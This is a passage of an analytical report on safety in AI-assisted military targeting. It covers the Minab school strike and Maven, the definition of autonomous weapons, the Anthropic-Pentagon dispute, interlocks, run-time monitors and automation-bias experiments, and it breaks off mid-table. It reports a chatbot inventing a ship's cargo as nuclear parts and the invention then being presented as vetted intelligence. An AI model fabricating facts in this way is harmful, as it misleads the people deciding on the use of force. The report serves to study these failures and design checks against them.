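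The reports of ignored warnings and of misplaced trust in Maven call for different fixes. If users lacked a warning, the software should provide one. If commanders overrode warnings, another would achieve little, and the system should instead block an out-of-date target until someone rechecks it. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies, but that does not show how many it missed.

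It is uncertain whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Reviewers had missed the error for years, and the Belgrade case shows that old data can lead to such a strike without AI. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with mistaken US strikes in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021. But Maven cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and a slower process might have given someone time to find the school's website or its entry on Google Maps.

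Several facts that could settle more of this are not public: what Maven displayed about the site, whether the database warnings applied to this entry, and whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence. Cohen reports that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review.

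In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that it had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The duty to verify a target applies whether or not software proposed it.

### Should the software count as a weapon?

Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, so software that assigns targets and directs drones to attack them could meet the definition without being part of a munition. CSIS therefore argues that the term should cover "any agent" able to do this, whether it is built into a munition or is software that commands one. The Directive's reviews would then cover the software as well as the drones.

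The Just Security essay argues for keeping the existing definitions and clarifying them, because loose terms make democratic oversight and international agreement harder. It also recommends that the Pentagon sort new uses of AI into clear categories. A narrower definition has a practical advantage too. If senior officials had to review every program that sorts intelligence, they would have less time for weapons that can fire without approval. But the essay acknowledges that autonomy may come to lie in a network of connected systems, which would make any definition centred on individual weapons harder to apply.

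The CSIS proposal is also unclear about which systems it covers. Its definition still requires that no operator intervenes. Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, has insisted that humans approved the Minab strike, according to Particle News, so Maven as used that day would not qualify. Yet the paper also says that the Directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. Under that broader version, Maven would probably have come under review.

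Engineers don't have to wait for the definition to change, because Standard 882E already grades software by how much control it has over a hazard. Its "influential" category covers software that informs an operator's decisions, but only if no operator action is needed to avoid a mishap. Targeting software doesn't meet that condition, because an officer has to remove a school if one appears on a proposed target list. The software therefore belongs in a stricter category, with more analysis and testing, even though it only informs decisions.

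### How general-purpose models fail

Targeting software increasingly includes general-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude, which are not built for one task and can answer questions, summarise documents and interpret images. Reports differ on Claude's role in the Iran war. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times writes that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither account shows whether Claude processed the Minab record.

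These models sometimes invent facts. *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026) recounts a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo in the spring of 2026. The chatbot combined public shipping data with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to present this finding as a standard intelligence report. Officials discovered the error when armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air.

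This failure applies directly to weapons because it happened in a real operation. The second use of AI may have been more dangerous because it presented a guess in the format officers associate with vetted intelligence. But CNN's sources were anonymous and the chatbot is unnamed. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, older, cheaper chatbots are especially prone to false results. A single case also can't show how often such errors occur.

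A model may also give different answers to the same question. A reviewer can check for this by asking about the same building many times, changing the wording and the order of the documents, and can treat the result as unknown if the answers vary. Consistent answers can still be wrong, because a model that relies on an outdated database entry may answer "naval facility" every time.

A model that interprets satellite images needs a separate test, because a model that answers text questions well may still miss a playground in a photograph. The test should use overhead images of schools, clinics and barracks, including buildings whose use has changed.

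The nearest equivalent for the example battery would be a training exercise in which the crew enters a simulated raid into the real computer. If a general-purpose model controlled the launcher and someone left the launcher connected, the model might fire at a real aircraft because its instructions described an exercise. A physical switch should therefore disconnect the launcher during training, regardless of the model's instructions. A model that can only summarise reports could not launch anything, but it might mix exercise data into a real target file.

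### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. The company argued that current models are not reliable enough for lethal decisions, according to Particle News. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first time it had done so to a US company, according to Gizmodo.

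The reliability argument depends on two premises. One is that models make serious errors too often to be trusted with lethal decisions. The case of the Chinese ship shows that such errors occur in real operations, but not how often. The other is that nothing in a fully autonomous weapon would catch such an error before it caused harm. Whether that is true depends on the design, because an interlock can block a launch without human involvement. The argument is therefore stronger against letting a model alone decide whether to fire than against giving it a narrow task with independent safeguards.

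The Pentagon's policy instead addresses who decides how the military uses a model. The government has a reasonable claim to that decision because it knows the mission and is accountable for the use of force. CSIS similarly argues that software this strategically important should not depend on the decisions of a company's chief executive. But a model can be unreliable even when its use is lawful. If suppliers may not restrict risky uses, the military must rely more on its own testing, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds.

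Minab doesn't settle the dispute. Anthropic's objection concerned weapons that act without a person, whereas humans reportedly approved the strike on the school.

### Checks a reviewer can require

Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person has no time or no separate evidence. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, adds to the problem. A reviewer should therefore ask what the approving officer can check.

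| Check | What the reviewer should ask for | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Source and date | For every fact about a target, who reported it, when someone last observed it and when it expires | Someone "revalidates" an old entry without looking at the site, and the entry appears current |
| Independent confirmation | A second source that does not draw on the first | Two databases repeat the same analyst's judgement |
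| Logged reasons | The evidence, doubts and software version at the time of approval | A model writes a plausible justification that had no effect on its ranking |
| Error rates by target type | Results from a random sample of proposed targets that people have checked thoroughly | A good average hides a bad result for one type |

A target's expiry date should depend on how soon the target is likely to move. A runway stays in place for decades, but a mobile launcher may leave within the hour. Once the date has passed, the software should withhold the target until someone checks it again.

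Suppose the headquarters above the example battery uses targeting software to find enemy drone launch sites. The software proposes 1,000 sites, 10 of which are harmless. A second analyst who checks the sites independently and catches 90 percent of such errors would leave one harmless site on the list. If the analyst consults the same database as the software, all 10 could remain.

Public sources can provide an inexpensive check on targets. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and sending any conflicts to a person. An enemy could label a barracks as a school, so the map entry should prompt a closer look but not settle the question alone.

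The log should keep the original documents and the exact instructions given to the model, because a model may not accurately explain how it reached its answer. It should also mark any text that AI wrote, so that readers don't mistake a polished summary for a vetted report. A US Senate committee has proposed requiring records of the data and logic behind target selection, along with a central record of failures and near misses. Liang is uncertain whether the bill will pass, but a military customer could write the same requirements into a contract.

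An assessment needs a separate error rate for each type of target. Suppose that 20 of the headquarters' 1,000 proposed sites are wrong, an error rate of 2 percent. If 900 of the sites are isolated launch pads and 9 of those are wrong, the error rate for launch pads is 1 percent. The other 100 sites are buildings in towns, where a mistake is most likely to kill civilians, and 11 of those are wrong, an error rate of 11 percent.

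No one can calculate such rates without finding out what the proposed sites really were. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. The sample should include sites that the software ranked low or left out, because a review of only the sites that forces attacked would not reveal real threats the software missed.

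## Limits, interlocks and monitors that stop a wrong engagement

Some wrong targets will still reach the decision to fire, even if engineers have carefully tested the classifier and checked the target records. Other safeguards therefore restrict where, when and at what a weapon may fire, regardless of how the target has been labelled. Under Military Standard 882E, engineered features like these take priority over warnings and training. Each safeguard stops a particular failure and depends on information or hardware that can itself go wrong.

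### Limits on area, time and target type

Commanders can set some limits before they switch a weapon on. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator.

The example battery could limit target type by setting a minimum speed for automatic fire. A threshold of 150 metres per second would protect crop dusters and helicopters even if the classifier labelled them hostile. It would not protect a friendly jet, and it would prevent automatic fire at the many attack drones that fly slower than the threshold.

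A limit on area prevents attacks outside a chosen piece of ground or sky, but how well it prevents wrong engagements depends on how well the commander knows who is inside. In 2024 Ukraine sent ten quadcopters towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). At the front, the drones switched to a mode in which software looked for any target within a set area and attacked it. Piloted drones later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers there, which led to the conclusion that the autonomous drones had killed them, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026).

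The story comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, and the cause of death is an inference. If he is right, safety depended almost entirely on the area limit. The software had to find targets, but not tell soldiers from civilians or one army from the other. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." That would include a lost friendly patrol, a civilian who had stayed behind or a wounded soldier whom the law protects. The test was a one-off, and two enemy deaths don't show how often such drones would hit someone else.

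A time limit supports the area limit because people can enter the area after it has been checked. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second can cover 2.7 kilometres in half an hour but only 450 metres in five minutes, so a shorter limit lets planners use a smaller margin of empty ground. The time limit depends on an accurate clock, and it fails if a crew keeps renewing the permission without checking the area again.

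### No-fire zones and IFF checks

A no-fire zone is a region the weapon may not fire into, however it has classified the target. Iran Air Flight 655 stayed inside its air corridor until the missile hit it, so an enforced zone over that corridor would have blocked the launch even though the crew believed the aircraft was an F-14. The zone would also protect an attacker flying through the corridor.

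A zone is in the right place only if the battery knows its own position. If a false navigation signal shifted the battery's estimated position by two kilometres, every zone would shift with it. The software also has to check where the missile will meet the target. If the example battery launches an interceptor as soon as it detects an attacker, the interceptor flies for about 22 seconds. An aircraft at 300 metres per second covers 6.7 kilometres in that time, so it could be outside the zone at launch and well inside it at impact.

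Zones also protect only the places on the list. The school in Minab was still labeled as military in the US target data, so a list of protected sites drawn from the same data would probably have left it out.

The IFF check comes next, and it stops shots at friendly aircraft whose transponders work. It needs working radios and current codes on both sides. As the Gettysburg case showed, an interlock will permit the launch if it treats a reply that was sent but lost as if the aircraft had never replied. The example battery could test for this by regularly challenging a transponder that the crew keeps on the base. If the battery receives no reply, the fault is probably in its own equipment, and the interlock can report "IFF not working". The test won't reveal a broken transponder on an aircraft, and it doesn't help identify civilian aircraft, which don't carry the military codes.

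### Arming conditions, inhibit signals and mechanical stops

Arming conditions protect the crew from an explosion on or just above the launcher by keeping the warhead from exploding until the missile has sensed its own launch and travelled a safe distance. Because the sensors must distinguish a launch from a knock, fuze designers use at least two separate locks that respond to different physical effects of a launch. A lock can still jam in the open position. Arming conditions do not protect an airliner 13 kilometres away, because the missile arms long before it gets there.

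A fire-inhibit signal blocks the launcher until a condition is met, such as a corridor being clear of friendly aircraft. If the launcher can fire whenever it isn't receiving a "stop" signal, a cut cable removes this protection without anyone noticing. Requiring a continuous "permit" signal is safer for friendly aircraft because a cut cable then blocks the launch, but damage to one cable can also disarm the battery in the middle of a raid. The signal should also come from separate hardware. In its 2021 guide to unmanned systems, the Department of Defense recommends separating safety-significant software from the rest physically and functionally, so that one fault can't both trigger a launch and permit it.

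Mechanical stops physically limit a weapon's movement. On 12 October 2007, during a live-fire exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa, an automated anti-aircraft gun swung out of its firing direction and shot into the soldiers beside it, killing nine. Journalists initially suspected a computer error, but South Africa's defence ministry later blamed a mechanical failure. The gun did not mistake a soldier for an aircraft in either account, so a better classifier or identity check would not have helped.

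A solid block on the mount, strong enough to stop the barrels from turning past a safe arc, works against both causes. A major advantage is that the engineer doesn't have to predict why the gun might swing. The block fails if it breaks, or if a crew sets it for the wrong arc or removes it to cover a wider sector. It is of limited use on the example battery because it can keep the launcher from pointing at the airbase's buildings, but a guided missile can turn after launch.

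### Abort, self-destruct and lost links

Once a missile is in the air, someone may still be able to stop it. The department's guide recommends an abort function that puts the system in a safe state. The example battery leaves little time to use one. An interceptor meets its target after about 22 seconds if it is fired at first detection, and after about eight if it is fired at the last possible moment. In that time, someone has to notice the mistake and get a command to the missile. In the Gettysburg case, the order to cease fire took almost five minutes.

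A missile that has missed its target can self-destruct on a timer, without a person having to act. This stops it from falling to the ground with a live warhead or turning towards another aircraft. Self-destruction fails if the timer or the charge fails, and even when it works, debris falls on whatever is below.

Drones that depend on a radio link also need a rule for what to do if they lose it. They can return, circle, land, destroy themselves or carry on with the attack. The guide recommends letting operators choose alternative recovery points, where the drone can come down safely, before or during a mission. Under the Directive, a weapon that can't stay within its limits must stop or get the operator's input, so if it has also lost its link, it must stop.

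Weapon designers have a reason not to make a drone abort when it loses its link, because an enemy who knows it will abort can stop it by jamming. The extreme case is a drone that never had a link. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New York Times, reports that operators directed the drone to a particular station and that software chose the target in the last stretch of the flight. The software had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded before it reached the tanks.

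Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why Ukrainian investigators think no human was steering the drones in the attack. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six sent out no radio signals. Investigators found small commercial Nvidia computers inside. One was unencrypted and held terrain images for navigation and code that showed the categories of target. This is much better evidence than there is for the Bakhmut test, although it comes from one side in the war. The Times's reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

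If the reconstruction is right, the limits on area and target type may both have worked as the designers intended. The drone went to the right place, and nobody has reported that it mistook a person for a tank. But limiting what the software looks for doesn't protect people nearby from the explosion. The operators had chosen a target in a city, where a crash a few metres short could kill bystanders, and they had no way to abort. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that for such a weapon, only what people enter before launch can count as human control. Safety also depends on those inputs, along with the drone's own sensors and software, because no check after launch can use current information from outside.

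### How a run-time monitor works

Most of the safeguards above are single conditions, but a run-time monitor checks a complex component continuously and can override it. The arrangement has a complex controller, a simple one and a rule for switching between them.

The complex controller operates in normal conditions and may contain a neural network whose behaviour nobody can fully verify. The simple controller can do very little, perhaps only level an aircraft's wings or withhold a launch, but engineers can check it thoroughly. The switching rule determines which controller is in charge. The department's guide cites ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, as an example. The standard calls the checked parts "pedigreed" and lets them constrain a "non-pedigreed" function that may be adaptive or unpredictable.

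The monitor has to switch controllers while recovery is still possible, before an aircraft is too low to pull up, for example. At each step, it calculates whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe if the complex controller stayed in control for one more step. If so, the complex controller keeps control; otherwise, the simple controller takes over immediately. The system therefore stays safe whatever mistakes the complex controller makes, as long as the calculation is right and the simple controller works.

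That guarantee holds only if the monitor measures the danger correctly, its rules include every bound that matters, and a safe action exists at every moment. Correct measurement is hard if the monitor uses the same faulty sensor as the component it is checking, and the monitor won't react to a danger outside its rules. Designers also have to choose a margin wide enough that small measurement errors don't make the monitor act too late, but a wide margin makes it intervene when nothing is wrong.

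The guide uses the wider term "deterministic checkpoint" for any point where a person or simple software reviews what the complex software plans to do. Deterministic software always gives the same output for the same input, so it can be verified. In one arrangement, the checkpoint gives the complex software a task, compares its plan with the bounds, and either authorises the plan or passes it to the operator with the result of the comparison. The checkpoint can also monitor whether decisions arrive at a sensible pace.

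### Evidence from a monitor on fighter aircraft

The best evidence that such monitors save lives comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US fighters. It prevents pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground, which typically happens when they black out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up or fixate on something else. These crashes account for 26 percent of F-16 losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

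Here the complex controller is the human pilot. The system uses precise navigation, a digital map of the terrain and data on the aircraft's performance to work out whether a collision is imminent. If so, at the last moment it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the acceleration of gravity. The pilot can override the system, according to *Auto GCAS*, an account by its maker, Lockheed Martin.

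The danger follows directly from physics. In a simplified example, a jet dives at 45 degrees over flat ground at 250 metres per second. It loses about 180 metres of height in the second it takes to roll level. The 5 g pull then bends its path into a curve with a radius of roughly 1,600 metres, and the jet loses another 470 metres before it levels out. The system therefore has to start the recovery at about 650 metres, plus a margin for errors in the map and the navigation.

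| Evidence | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests, completed in 2010 | 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights, no failures | Air Combat Command |
| First years of service, to 2016 | Four saves, on a fleet of more than 600 equipped F-16s | Air Combat Command |
| Service since 2014, latest save in July 2020 | 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Latest published total | 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved | Lockheed Martin |

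Air Combat Command, the US Air Force's fighter command, describes an impressive test record, but it doesn't rule out rare failures. With no failures in 1,670 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560 at 95 percent confidence. The saves are more convincing, because an aircraft diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed without the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped to develop the system, and Lockheed Martin both have an interest in its success, but their counts are consistent with each other.

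An automatic pull-up at the wrong moment can spoil an attack run or endanger a jet in close formation. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains why the designers gave preventing nuisance warnings a higher priority than recovering the aircraft. A pilot who is tired of false activations may also switch the system off and lose its protection. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in the system depended on it being free of false activations.

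According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, changes since 2010 have widened the system's protection and made it less likely to be a nuisance to pilots. Engineers adjusted the path predictions, the recovery manoeuvres, the height margins and how the system communicates with the pilot. None of these accounts gives the number of needless pull-ups in service alongside the number of saves, so the trade-off in daily flying remains unclear.

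### Why the evidence transfers only partly

A monitor can easily compute whether an aircraft is about to hit the ground from its position, its speed and a map of terrain that hardly changes. But no quantity a radar can measure establishes whether a target is a civilian. A monitor that had to determine this would need its own classifier, and would then no longer be simple or easy to verify.

The example battery's monitor can still answer narrower questions:

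| Question before launch | What the monitor needs | How reliable the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Has the permission for automatic fire expired? | A clock | High |
| Has the battery fired more often in the last minute than its limit allows? | A counter | High |
| Will the missile enter a no-fire zone? | Positions, speeds and a map | High if navigation and tracking are sound |
| Did the IFF equipment pass its latest test? | The test result | High, but only for faults the test can reveal |
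| Is the aircraft civilian? | Knowledge of who is on board and why | Low, because the monitor has only indirect evidence |

The first four are worth having. The limit on launches would also contain the damage from an error that many batteries share. But a battery could satisfy all four and still shoot down a charter flight that had strayed out of its corridor. Designers can add checks for signs that an aircraft is civilian, such as a civil transponder code or a steady climb from a known airport. Each of these would have counted towards identifying Flight 655 as civilian. But an enemy who learns the rules can imitate the signs. The fighter system doesn't have this problem, because an enemy can't disguise the ground.

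The simple controller's action also carries different risks in the two cases. Pulling up is almost always harmless, and the system can wait until the last second, when the prediction is most certain. Withholding fire can get people killed, and waiting doesn't necessarily make an aircraft's identity clearer. A wrongly blocked shot is also harder to recognize than a needless pull-up, which the pilot notices at once, because the crew may never learn what the aircraft was.

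The saves therefore support the architecture, with its small checked component and predictive switching rule, and are good evidence for monitors that enforce limits on place, time and number of shots. They don't show how well any monitor would recognise a civilian.

### What an independent identity check achieves

Because identity isn't directly computable, the battery has to rely on a check that is sometimes wrong. On a busy day its classifier flags 4.95 of the 990 harmless tracks. If it fired automatically at every flagged track, that would mean almost five false engagements. Suppose that the designers add an identity check that uses transponder replies and flight plans but not the classifier's output, and that blocks the launch when it recognises a track as harmless. Suppose also that it wrongly fails 2 percent of harmless tracks, meaning that it doesn't clear them. Then

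false engagements per day = harmless tracks flagged × share that the check fails to clear = 4.95 × 0.02 ≈ 0.1

| Condition of the identity check | Harmless tracks it fails to clear | False engagements per busy day |
|---|---|---|
| No check | All | 4.95 |
| Working normally | 2% | 0.1 |
| Degraded, for example by jamming or a faulty receiver | 30% | 1.5 |

The check removes 98 percent of the false engagements, far more than any likely improvement in the classifier would. But it still leaves one false engagement in ten busy days, which is on the border between "frequent" and "probable" on the example scale in Standard 882E. The risk of a fatal mishap is high in either category. The battery would need further safeguards, such as corridors, a speed limit or a crew with time to veto, before anyone could reasonably let it fire automatically at aircraft.

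Both results assume the two errors are independent. A damaged friendly jet may break that assumption, because it flies erratically and its transponder is dead. If one in five of the classifier's false alarms had a cause that also defeated the check, those alone would produce 0.99 false engagements a day. The remaining 3.96 false alarms would add 0.08, for a total of about 1.07, more than ten times the original estimate. The check would still pass its own tests, so the engineer should measure its error rate on the tracks the classifier misidentifies, not only on ordinary traffic.

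The check also reduces protection somewhat. If it wrongly cleared 1 percent of attackers, the battery would fire on average at 9.8 of the ten attackers on a busy day instead of 9.9. An enemy who could imitate a friendly reply or follow a filed flight plan would get considerably more attackers past the check.

### Which state is safe?

If the battery holds fire when a safeguard fails, it protects every friendly aircraft in range but leaves the base open to attack. The department's guide defines a safe state as one that poses an acceptable level of risk for the current mode and environment. For example, an armed weapon is in a safe state when it engages a target, but not during transport. No single state can therefore be safe for the battery at all times.

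Whether a battery should hold fire when its IFF receiver fails depends on how many attackers it faces and how harmful a wrong shot is compared with an attacker that gets through. For a rough calculation, suppose that the receiver has failed and the crew must approve each shot. The earlier fault tree gave a rate of 0.5 wrong shots per busy day for this case. Suppose also that the crew approves every shot at a flagged attacker and that every interceptor hits. Holding fire then prevents 0.5 wrong shots a day but lets through 9.9 attackers that the battery would otherwise have stopped. It does less harm overall only if a wrong shot is more than about 20 times as harmful as an attacker that gets through. With one attacker a day, the ratio falls to about two. With none, holding fire lets no attackers through.

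The ratio varies because a small drone might damage a hangar or kill dozens of people in a barracks, and a wrong shot might hit an aircraft whose pilot ejects or a full airliner. The crew also doesn't know in advance how many attackers will come. The calculation still explains why holding fire can be right on a quiet night and disastrous during a raid.

Designers can often avoid the stark choice with intermediate states:

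| Response to a failed IFF receiver | Benefit | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hold all fire | No friendly aircraft is at risk from the battery | Every attacker gets past the battery |
| End automatic fire but let the crew approve shots | The crew can use other evidence | The crew may take silence for proof of hostility |
| Fire only at objects too fast to be aircraft | Protects friendly aircraft and keeps some missile defence | The example battery's attackers fly no faster than a jet |
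| Pass the sector to a neighbouring battery | Keeps both kinds of protection | Needs a working data link and a neighbour within range |
| Send friendly aircraft to another base | Makes a wrong shot less likely | Takes time, and some aircraft may lack the fuel |

The guide recommends choosing the safe state in advance, because the example battery's attackers reach the base only 67 seconds after detection. Restarting a Patriot in 1991 took 60 to 90 seconds, so a battery that restarted after a fault could be out of action for an entire attack. The commander can decide beforehand which response applies at each threat level, and the equipment should display the current state so that a new watch knows it. The guide also says crews should consider a system unsafe until they have verified that it is in a safe state, so a screen that reads "holding fire" isn't enough if the launcher may have missed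 the command.

An enemy can also exploit an automatic response to IFF failure. If the battery always holds fire, an attacker can keep it from firing by jamming IFF. If it always keeps firing, the same jamming may lead it to shoot down friendly aircraft. Engineers can make this harder by giving the battery other ways to identify friendly aircraft, such as shared tracks from a radar aircraft, so that losing one source doesn't force either response.

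## What a human supervisor can and cannot catch

No interlock in the example battery can determine who is aboard an aircraft, so the last check on a target's identity often falls to the operator, and it offers little protection if the operator has no time to make it.

### The time budget

An attacker flying at 300 metres per second takes 50 seconds to get from 20 km, where the radar first detects it, to 5 km, the closest point at which the battery may intercept it. The interceptor needs 8.3 seconds to reach that point. Suppose that the computer takes another 10 seconds to form a track and classify it. That leaves the operator 31.7 seconds:

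time for decisions = (detection distance − intercept distance) ÷ attacker speed − interceptor flight time − time to form and classify the track

If six attackers arrive together and one operator handles them all, each gets about 5 seconds.

| Situation | Time for all decisions | Time per track |
|---|---|---|
| Six attackers, one operator | 31.7 s | 5.3 s |
| The same, with three false alarms among them | 31.7 s | 3.5 s |
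| Radar detects the attackers at 30 km | 65 s | 10.8 s |
| Two operators take three attackers each | 31.7 s | 10.6 s |
| Attackers are slow drones, flying at 50 m/s | 282 s | 47 s |
| Attackers are missiles, flying at 1,000 m/s | None | None |

On a busy day, one flag in three is wrong, so six attackers typically come with three false alarms. A second operator doubles the time available for each track only if the two never look at the same track or stop to confer. Extra staff would not help against the fastest missiles, because the last moment to launch passes before the computer has classified the track.

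An operator has no more time to veto a shot than to approve one, but the choice of rule determines what happens to tracks nobody has examined. Unexamined attackers get through if the crew must approve each shot, while a battery that fires unless someone objects will shoot at unexamined airliners.

Five seconds is probably too short for a real check. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) asked volunteers to label objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not. For each object, the volunteers read data such as its speed, altitude and identification response, then followed a printed decision tree. This took 9 to 15 seconds on average. At 12 seconds per object, the battery's operator would have time to check only two of the six attackers. Checking all six would take 72 seconds, so the radar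 would have to detect them at about 32 km. Trained crews may work faster, but the volunteers could rest after every two-minute round and were not under attack.

The crew of the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had less than 10 seconds to decide whether to fire, according to Hawley.

### What decades with Patriot crews revealed

Operators can also fail when they have plenty of time. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, began working on the Patriot system in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls that after the 2003 shoot-downs, the general in charge of Army air defence asked him how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay highly vigilant for long periods in which nothing unusual happens, and says that a long run of correct results makes them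 less likely to carry out checks.

Automation also weakens the skills an operator needs in an emergency. People who rarely control a system by hand are slower to notice problems and to take over. Operators also need more expertise than before, because they have to understand how the software reaches its decisions to know when to overrule it. After the 1991 Gulf War, however, the Army reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews. Hawley adds in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that becoming competent at such a job takes several years of full-time work, and that routine Army postings move people on too soon.

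Patriot's design gave operators few chances to intervene. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among aircraft, where tracks are more ambiguous. The mode was nearly all-or-nothing, so after the Tornado was lost, commanders put launchers on standby to get a second look before each shot.

This improvised safeguard failed when a false missile track appeared. The battalion's tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so one fired and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference and says that the interceptor's seeker then found the jet. His 2007 study instead said that the jet itself was misclassified. In both accounts, a person controlled the last step before launch but did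 not realise what the command would do.

Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. In his experience, officials would say humans were in control even if that meant little more than "a warm body" at the console.

Hawley's evidence comes mainly from interviews, documents and observation, not controlled experiments. It gains some support from an unpublished 1992 paper in which he warned of the same problems. A specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. But Hawley says that people in his field can predict the kinds of error well, but not their number or timing. An assessor can therefore use his work to list what might go wrong with the battery's crew, but not to estimate how often.

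### Rejecting good advice

Operators, and the military as a whole, can also trust a machine too little. Hawley warns that crews who supervise too closely during a mass missile attack may be overwhelmed, and he supports a high level of automation for that case. After the second shoot-down in 2003, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more missiles came.

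False alarms encourage this kind of distrust. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) studied aids that help sonar operators find mines. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, they explain that designers usually set target-recognition software to avoid misses, which produces more false alarms and may reduce operators' trust. On a day with one attacker, five in six of the example battery's flags are wrong, so an operator who learned to dismiss every flag would usually be right but would miss the attacker.

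People may also defer to a machine more readily about what a picture shows than about what is right. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of a robot's advice on military ethical dilemmas, participants often said that they didn't trust a computer's morals, and none mentioned following the robot blindly. What they said about their trust may differ from what they would do.

### Experiments on automation bias

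Automation bias can lead an operator to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The experiments below mainly cover the first error.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The estimated chance of changing it after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

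Changing an answer is not always a mistake, though, because someone who is guessing has little accuracy to lose by taking advice. In practice rounds with no time limit, participants had correctly identified an average of only 53 percent of the aircraft, when guessing would give 50 percent.

A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), separated good changes of answer from bad ones. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young, university-educated civilians who had taken the same test in the earlier survey. On the easier aircraft, participants could check the answer against a guide. Wrong AI advice changed the cadets' answers in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those with correct advice, and the civilians' in 9.0 percent. In only the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent, after adjustment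 for differences such as age and practice scores.

This is encouraging evidence about future officers, but it doesn't establish that military training caused the difference. The Army had selected the cadets, and they took the test in 2025, while the civilians took it in 2022. The cadets were also not experienced weapon operators at the end of a long watch. The test could not detect failures to act when no warning was given, which matter a great deal for a crew watching a mostly quiet screen.

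Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent. These figures probably exaggerate distrust. The number of trials suggests that they include every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A participant who was right from the start and kept that answer may therefore have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

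People deferred much more in two simulated drone-strike experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants briefly saw eight images, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants could reconsider before deciding whether to fire a missile.

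| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
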